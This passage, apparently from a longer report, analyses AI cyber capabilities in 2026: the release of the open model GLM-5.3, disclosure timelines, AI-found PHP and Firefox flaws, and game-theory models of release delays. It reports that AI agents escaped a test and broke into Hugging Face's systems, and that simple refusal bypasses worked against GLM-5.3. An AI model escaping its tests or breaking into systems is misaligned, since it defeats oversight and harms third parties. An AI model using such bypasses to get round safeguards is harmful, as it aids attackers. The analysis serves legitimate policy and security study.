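In July, Britain's AISI estimated the length of that delay. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open models with older closed ones to work out how long ago the best closed models performed equally well.

AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model that was five months older.

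AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It treated the network test as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. No defenders were watching them, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company. AISI had also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. Safeguards barely slowed the work. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers then asked again.

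Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed models, had made some of the largest jumps in ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would make similar jumps. An open model might stay four months behind closed models while progress is steady, but take much longer to match a sudden jump.

An early result suggested that it might. In July, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI found it better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it failed on all 41 tasks to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20.

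### The August announcement

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, having trained the base model of GLM-5.2 further on practical tasks. Z.ai wrote in the model card for *GLM-5.3* that skill at cyberattacks "developed faster than we expected". But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

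Z.ai published its own test scores with the announcement, and Anthropic later ran further tests.

| Test | Tested by | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: triggering known bugs | Z.ai | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards a full exploit | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) |
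| Taking full control of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% | 6% (Mythos Preview) |

Z.ai gave the Mythos 5 scores for comparison, and Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters. In CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, a model has to produce an input that triggers a known bug rather than find a new one. ExploitBench uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, and gives credit for each step towards a working attack. GLM-5.3 scored more than double its predecessor's 24.4 percent on ExploitBench but was still well behind Mythos 5.

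Z.ai said that selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings during the two-week delay, while the company finished its own assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

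The delay applied to the weights, but perhaps not to use of the model. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners. But *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian technology firm noze, treats the model as already usable through Z.ai's online service on 18 August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions starting at $18 a month. If these two accounts are right, paying customers could use GLM-5.3 behind Z.ai's filters while the partners were still testing it.

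noze dates the weights to 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, came under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The main model's licence copies the MIT text and adds one condition. A company that sells access to the model as a service, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion a year, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The clause applies to cloud companies large enough to screen their customers. It does not apply to a person running the model in private. By 2 September people had downloaded the main model 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times.

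### What the partners did, and what two weeks could fix

Much of the outside work that Z.ai publicised was finished before the delay began. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Working with Z.ai, they had used the model to examine real software and confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Clouditera Security submitted 56 percent of the findings. These trials showed how useful the model could be to defenders, but did not test whether its safeguards would stop an attacker.

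There is much less information about the two weeks themselves. The model card released with the weights contains benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but not the names of any security partners, the results of their evaluation or any changes that followed from it. OpenAI's partners in 2019 worked under restrictive terms, but OpenAI described what each had studied, and two of them produced results that readers could assess.

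Z.ai told Reuters that it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on Z.ai's own computers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without these safeguards. The downloaded weights keep the effects of the training, but AISI notes that anyone who has the weights can often undo it easily. Z.ai acknowledged when it announced the model that it would not be able to control how people changed or used it.

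Z.ai's two-week delay had little to do with how long repairs take, and the company did not claim otherwise. On 18 August its public register showed that it had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws and was keeping 2,383 secret, presumably in most cases because the software's makers had not finished a fix. In Project Glasswing, maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so Z.ai's delay was about long enough for a repair that began on the first day, but far too short for a queue of thousands. Christey and Wysopal's 2002 draft had aimed for 30 days, and Project Zero allows 90. Unless Z.ai and the vendors cleared almost the whole list in one week, the company published a tool that could find many of these flaws again while they were still open to attack.

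### Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

A few days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published advice for companies' security teams. He wrote that open models were only months behind the best closed ones, and that an open model due at the end of August would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that his post linked to GLM-5.3.

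Brockman was writing after some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. He urged companies to use AI to find their security weaknesses before attackers did, which is sound advice but also serves OpenAI's commercial interests. When he used ChatGPT to check his personal website, it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes.

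Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It concluded that GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview. The differences in the last two rows of the table are small enough to be due to chance. Both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero on the test of taking full control of a program.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes another trial, in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

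Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass the model's refusals. These worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The published model's safeguards were weak, whatever the partners had reported in August. Vonk estimates that removing the safeguards entirely costs about $1,200.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open models, so its comparison needs outside support. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks. In October, the security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, but trailed the leading models. These findings support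 Anthropic's view of the model's rank among open models, but they do not establish how close it is to Mythos Preview.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the question AISI had left open in July was answered within weeks. GLM-5.3's weights came out exactly 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. That was roughly the head start Glasswing's partners had over anyone with an open model, and it is near the lower end of AISI's range. In June Anthropic had expected many companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but one company came close in less than three months.

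### The case for publishing the weights

Hugging Face's experience in July is the best counterargument. While dealing with the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company first tried an American model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model's strict limits on cybersecurity made it useless, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. A filter cannot easily distinguish a defender studying an attack from a person planning one.

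This is stronger evidence against clumsy filters than for open weights. A vetted-access programme could have given Hugging Face a less restricted American model if the company had applied before it needed one. But few organisations will have applied in advance, and an open model requires no application.

Z.ai made the argument more broadly. It wanted small security teams and the maintainers of free software to have advanced defensive tools, and offered to scan some of their projects for flaws. The open world, it wrote, "must also have an open shield." Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, had his engineers try GLM-5.3 and expected its low price to benefit defensive work. This was a real gain for a hospital or a lone programmer outside Glasswing.

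However, the gain is mostly in finding flaws, and maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. A defender has to find a flaw, get it repaired and get the repair installed, while an attacker only has to find it and write an exploit. Making flaws easier to find therefore helps attackers sooner than defenders, at least until repairs speed up too.

Other supporters of open models are less concerned with security. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a concentration of power. AISI adds that some safety research requires the weights, and that users can rely on a model that its developer cannot withdraw. The Commerce Department's order in June showed that withdrawal can happen overnight. But a developer could provide most of these benefits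 by releasing a model less skilled at hacking, rather than the most capable attack tool available.

Such a model may be hard to make, because much of the skill of attacking software probably comes from general programming ability. A model that can understand a large program well enough to repair it has most of what it needs to attack it. A developer that held back this skill might have to accept a model that is worse at programming, and Z.ai competes on programming.

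### Lambert's second thoughts

By early October, the disaster some people had feared from open models had not happened. In August, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking tools. More than a month after the weights came out, he saw little public evidence of change, and he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had become freely available in April. He thought there would have been more attacks in that case, but that they would have accelerated existing trouble rather than created a new kind of danger.

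Widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, then had a run of critical flaws that people began to call "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry maintains its software, and he gave more credit to those who had calmly predicted a period of instability.

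Lambert still thought others had exaggerated. One podcast host had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands. As a counterexample, Lambert cited Epoch AI, which had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that steals files from Firefox users. The exploit was real, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the page, and finding a flaw is only one step in doing harm.

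Lambert's claim about April has a weakness he does not discuss, which is that GLM-5.3 reached the public after Glasswing's partners had spent 20 weeks finding and repairing flaws. A quiet September shows how the world coped with such a model after those repairs, but an attacker in April would have faced software that lacked them. The restriction Lambert considered unnecessary may even have helped keep September quiet.

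Lambert made his own distinction between technology companies having to work much harder to keep their users safe and public infrastructure failing. At the end of October, he saw plenty of the former. Companies running large digital services had so far faced the worst of the trouble, though he acknowledged that this could change.

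## PHP and cryptography: flaws that AI models found in late 2026

The "Black October" flaws that troubled Lambert included two in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, by some estimates. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker run code on a server without having an account there. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI, and a coalition of maintainers and companies spent ten weeks preparing fixes in secret before the news leaked.

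### A problem first noticed in 2024

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to a 2024 audit, the first by outsiders in years. While fixing a fault the auditors had reported, a PHP developer noticed signs of a deeper one in PHP's memory management. The security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody knew how.

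Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, called the delay "a structural failure". PHP's team took the problem more seriously than the vendors Schneier had criticised in 2001, but it had no working exploit to prove the danger.

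An AI-assisted audit proved that attackers could exploit the old problem to take over servers. The security firm Calif began the audit on 30 July 2026 through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that provides security engineers and AI models to help maintainers of free software, and reported the result on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security firm Trail of Bits also found the flaws during an audit.

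Some of these discoveries were more independent than others. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on the same day as the patches, states that Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own researchers presumably used similar models, which would help to explain why both reports arrived on the same day. According to OpenAI, Wiz found both flaws independently. An attacker with a comparable model might have found them too, and the maintainers could not know whether one had.

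### Ten weeks of preparation and a leak

From 11 August the repair was the top priority for all the Foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections. A common protection is a firewall rule, which blocks malicious traffic before it reaches a website and gives the owner more time to install a patch. Companies that package PHP for their own customers received the repair early so they could release it at the same time as everyone else.

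The plan held until two days before the release date. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' official identification numbers began to circulate online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped people who were trying to build exploits. The maintainers could not release the patches immediately because they were still packaging them. The Foundation says that early the next morning Chainguard, a company with advance access, published software that contained the fix. Attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users still had nothing to install. Chainguard did not reply to Greig's questions.

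PHP released the patches later on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. By 30 October, though, mass attacks had mostly not happened, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. This was probably due partly to the weeks of preparation, but their effect is hard to separate from that of owners shutting down their sites.

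Many servers will stay vulnerable because PHP issued patches only for the versions it still maintains. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. On 19 November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) attributes one of them to an October fix that had not fully worked. Someone had made another flaw public two days after the October release, and users waited almost four weeks for its patch (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

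### Whether a rumour is enough

In 2008 researchers needed 13 days to work out Kaminsky's DNS flaw. A person with a capable model can now test many guesses quickly, so knowing that a particular program has a serious flaw may be enough to find it. OpenAI similarly warned after the PHP case that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

The events of 20 October support this fear only in part. Rumours were enough to make the maintainers abandon their date and end the period of secrecy. But the people building exploits soon had the video as well, and the Foundation found no working exploit among those it examined that evening. The case therefore does not establish that a model can build a working attack from a rumour alone.

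### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI used the PHP case to propose a procedure for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a repair. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the repair and for similar flaws.
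2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A distributor might adapt the repair to an older version, and a security company might write firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.
4. Once the repair and the release plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
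5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on how it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision, and each participant gets only the information its job requires. The group reconsiders the schedule if the flaw leaks, attackers start to use it, or slow repairs increase the danger.

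The procedure adds two things to the one that Christey and Wysopal drafted in 2002. AI models attack the repair before its release, which might catch an incomplete fix like PHP's, and governments have a role. But the plan sets no time limit, and OpenAI asked maintainers and others how long it should be. It also asked how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. Notifying more organisations lets more defenders prepare, but one careless recipient can undo that preparation for everyone else. In PHP's case, both of the organisations that the Foundation named in its account of the leak had legitimate access.

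OpenAI also asked whether, after release, governments or operators should ever use a flaw to patch a system they own but can no longer log in to. This could reach some servers that ordinary updates miss, but it would mean breaking into a machine to repair it.

### Thirty days instead of ninety

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would give software makers much less time to fix the flaws it finds before it publishes them. Until then it had followed the 90-day norm popularized by Google's Project Zero. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new limits, which apply to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

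| | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of less serious flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before involving an outside coordinator if a maintainer does not respond | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a patch before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic argued that the old norm rested on two assumptions that no longer hold: that repairs move at human speed, and that a second person was unlikely to find the same flaw soon. It wrote that AI models can now help write repairs, and that it was seeing the same flaws found again more often as models improved. It no longer believed that a flaw would stay private for 90 days.

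The argument from rediscovery is the stronger of the two. Anthropic gave no figures, but the PHP reports are consistent with it, and so is Garrity's finding that somebody had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret mainly leaves users uninformed. Publication still has a drawback, because it reveals the flaw to every attacker, including any who would not have found it.

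There is less evidence for faster repair. PHP's team had several possible fixes in 2024 and could not choose between them, and using a model to write code does not settle whether a fix should break other people's programs. Even with several people working full time, the repair took 71 days from Calif's report to the release. A 30-day limit would have run out on 10 September. Anthropic would probably have granted an extension, because its policy allows one for software that is hard to update and for flaws in technical standards. But an exception that covers the most widely used software will matter a great deal.

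Maintainers also have more reports to deal with. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. Since 1 July the team had published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A person reviews every report and works on every patch. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026), its June announcement of the programme, that maintainers had to sort more reports with the same resources.

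The volume is likely to grow. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run in which the company's system confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take over a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw, and OpenAI reported that maintainers were acting quickly. But Linux has many paid developers, unlike most of the projects in Glasswing's backlog.

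Anthropic accepted that shorter limits might put more pressure on maintainers. It promised to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. The limits do not apply to findings that no person has checked. Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days before it would publish serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit. This deadline will be an early test of the policy, since thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch in November. Publishing the serious ones might bring maintainers more help, but it would also give attackers a list of unpatched flaws.

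### From a published repair to an attack

Even a quick fix leaves users exposed for a while. Mozilla, like many makers of open-source software, adds fixes to Firefox's public code before it sends the new version to users. It describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. Christey and Wysopal had warned that people could infer a flaw from its fix, but doing so used to take rare skill.

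In the test that Lambert cited, Epoch AI examined whether a freely available model could do the work. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and all public information up to that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then gave it no further help. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose the flaws and build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer.

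It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Firefox has about 200 million users, and an attacker could have stolen saved passwords or login data from those who opened a page containing the attack.

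Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian Linux news site. All of the attacks also used the same unpublished flaw, which the model found anew each time. The model therefore showed some skill at discovering flaws as well as at reading patches. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, before Epoch AI published its results.

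A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000, though a stronger model might succeed. A small criminal group could afford the Firefox attack and would not need an expert to guide it, but the result does not mean that criminals were already doing this.

Anthropic had run a related test with Mythos Preview a few months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that the model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. GLM-5.3's six out of six does not show that it did better, because Anthropic counted individual repairs, while Epoch AI let GLM-5.3 choose the most promising ones for each version. The change was in access, because anyone could download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards.

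Epoch AI advised software makers to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing repairs together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal. Makers can do both themselves, but this makes open development harder, because volunteers review each other's work in public and a repair that only a few people see before release gets less review.

### The December statement on cryptography

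PHP's maintainers could release a patch for everyone to install, but the disclosure that followed in December concerned mathematics, which no vendor can repair. Cryptography relies on very hard mathematical problems to keep messages private and prove who sent them. If somebody finds an easier way to solve one of these problems, every product that relies on it becomes weaker, even if the product's code has no mistakes.

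On 2 December the National Security Agency and two other American federal bodies announced that "American SI companies" had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. SI is the government's abbreviation for "super intelligence". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

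OpenAI and Anthropic did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

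On 2 December, the three government bodies jointly said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if an attack is too expensive to use on ordinary people but worthwhile against state secrets, though neither notice confirms this.

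The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST has already published standards for it. These rest on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI both stated that the weaknesses do not affect the new standards. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other organisations may need longer because they have to find and replace the old methods in every product they run. The move will not protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and may later be able to read.

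Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was still a candidate for standardisation, and another on a deliberately weakened form of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk, and it helped researchers to choose better methods. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such work, because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. The December findings partly support his view, because a tested replacement was ready, but they also concern methods that people were still using.

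Withholding the methods was therefore reasonable, and telling the government first made sense when no single vendor could act. But neither company set an end date or promised to publish the methods once most systems have moved off the affected cryptography, so outsiders may never be able to check how serious the weaknesses were. They also cannot easily decide what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, uses elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies have not said whether that mathematics is affected.

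Secrecy may not last until the move is complete, either. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Other researchers can also learn from the announcement that AI can find such weaknesses and that they should look outside the post-quantum standards. This reveals far less than a method would, but more than the rumour that upset PHP's schedule.

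### How a model release changes other people's deadlines

A software maker can safely keep a flaw secret only until someone else finds it, and once a repair is published, users who haven't installed it are safe only until someone turns it into an attack. A widely available model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws shortens both periods for every software maker. Mozilla had no part in Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3, but within weeks Mozilla's usual way of publishing repairs had become much more dangerous.

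Software makers can repair and deliver their software faster, but testing, packaging and installing a fix still take time. If someone else with a model can find the flaw before that work is finished, no disclosure date fully protects users. An AI developer deciding whether to release such a model therefore needs to consider how quickly software makers can deliver fixes, as well as whether its own safeguards are ready.

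Software makers do get some warning. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. When a developer announces a restricted model with a new ability to attack software, other companies can therefore assume they have roughly that long before anyone can download something similar. For PHP's maintainers, six months would have covered the ten weeks of repair work, but not the two years that had passed without a decision on the underlying problem.

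## When a delay before release helps, and who should set it

AI developers have mostly chosen their own delays, one model at a time. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months, while Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for 11 days. Two recent proposals would turn these decisions into rules, at least for models that are good at attacking software. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to calculate how long defenders should have a new model before attackers can get it. Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, has published a framework for deciding who gets this early access and who makes the rules.

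### A game with three players

The players are a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by committing to a window of W weeks, during which the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The laboratory can also embargo the new model, so that neither gets it. The defender and attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and the others respond to it.

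Each week, each side may attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt succeeds with probability κ (kappa), which depends on the step and the AI model that side uses.

An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. A week of attacks does 1 unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more users install it. Landolt and colleagues assume that the share of users with the patch grows by about 11 percentage points a week, because the average repair time in industry data is 63 days.

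The laboratory chooses W to maximise

U(W) = u(W) − kW

where u(W) is the defender's welfare (the expected damage as a negative number, less a small cost for the defender's work) and k is what each week of delay costs the laboratory. Landolt and colleagues solve the contest backwards from the final week for every possible window, and then pick the window with the highest U.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

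If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up these averages for each side shows which is likely to finish first. The table does this for one flaw, using the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender releases a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after | Ahead |
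|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving the better model to both attacker and defender speeds up both, but it helps the attacker more. The attacker has fewer steps to complete, the new model improves most at writing exploits, and users install patches no faster than before. The defender gets ahead only by having a better model than the attacker.

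The full game gives the same result. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o, the weakest model in the study, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changes the defender's welfare (from −13.79 to −13.22). If the attacker stays with Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's welfare improves to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. An embargo does not give the defender a better model than the attacker, so it protects the defender little better than a public release.

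Landolt and colleagues find that the best early-access period for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks when there are two flaws and about 12 weeks when there is one. When they varied their estimates at random, some period of early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the trials for each of the four model upgrades they studied.

### What the result depends on

The game's most important assumption is that the attacker stays one model behind for the whole window. The game has one laboratory, no rivals and no leaks. GLM-5.3's weights appeared 20 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, so a 24-week window would still have been open after much of the advantage it was meant to protect had gone.

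The game also has a single defender, who gets the model immediately and represents everyone with something to fix. In practice, many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were in software maintained by volunteers who had no access to the model.

The right length for the window is much less certain than the case for having one. No public data show what a delay costs a laboratory. Landolt and colleagues assumed that a week of delay costs one-twentieth as much as a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw, a value they picked from the range in which a limited window is best. The best window in their game also doubles when a second flaw is added, and nobody has solved the game for the thousands of flaws that a real model finds.

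The 80 to 95 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The probabilities came from five simulated security experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who read benchmark results and estimated each κ. The random trials reflect how much these five disagreed, so they cannot reveal a mistake that all five shared.

The analysis also assumes that the defender can see how far the attacker has got and that the attacker cares only about causing damage. These two assumptions probably distort the results less than the others. Landolt and colleagues argue that neither creates the benefit of early access, which comes from the gap between the models. They also found that the probabilities of writing and testing a patch affected the outcome most, which agrees with Glasswing's experience that repair was the bottleneck.

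### A worked example

Suppose that a new model could exploit 1,000 flaws, and that defenders fix a constant share r of the remaining flaws each week. A delay of t weeks before release would leave 1,000 × (1 − r)^t flaws unfixed.

| Share fixed each week | Left after 8 weeks | Left after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 851 | 591 |
| 10% | 430 | 65 |
| 20% | 168 | 3 |

At a patch rate of 10 percent a week, waiting half a year removes most of the danger. If nothing is patched, a delay only postpones the attacks, because just as many flaws remain when it ends. The 2 percent row roughly matches Anthropic's record in open-source software, where at most about 40 percent of the flaws reported by May 2026 had a known patch by November.

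Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model in week 8, while the first developer still plans to wait until week 26. If defenders fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each week, 430 will still be open when attackers get the rival's model. Defenders will fix another 365 by week 26, but the first developer's delay no longer stops attackers from exploiting them in the meantime. The delay may even slow repairs if some defenders are still waiting for access. Once the rival's release date is fixed, only faster repairs can reduce the number of flaws open in week 8. Doubling the repair rate to 20 percent a week would cut that number from 430 to 168.

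Real repairs are less regular than this. Defenders may fix the worst flaws first, which would make a short delay more valuable than one would estimate from the totals. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws.

### When attackers have another source

The arrival of a rival model is uncertain, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds this uncertainty into the calculation. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need 1/μ years on average, attackers need 1/λ years to find a substitute, and each has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. The probability that a window of τ years succeeds is then

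P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, attackers take a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95). If defenders take six months on average, a six-month window succeeds about 52 percent of the time. Extending the window to a year raises this to 64 percent, while keeping it at six months and halving the time defenders need raises it to 74 percent. With these numbers, helping defenders work faster is better than giving them more time.

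Like Howard in 2019, Commey warns that withholding a model can hinder small defenders more than the worst attackers. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, train its own model on the restricted one's answers, or use a foreign model. If attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, the restriction gives attackers a head start.

This is not enough to show that immediate release is better. Amateur attackers have few alternatives to a released model, so they gain most from a release. Nobody can recall open weights once they are out. Commey compared controlled access, early access for defenders, and open weights with and without safeguards, and found that each was best for some parameter values. The choice therefore depends on quantities that developers rarely publish, such as how soon each group could get a similar model elsewhere.

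A restriction may also affect how soon a rival appears. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have caught up with American models partly by training on those models' answers. Limiting a model to a few users would slow such copying but not prevent it.

### Aspen Digital's framework

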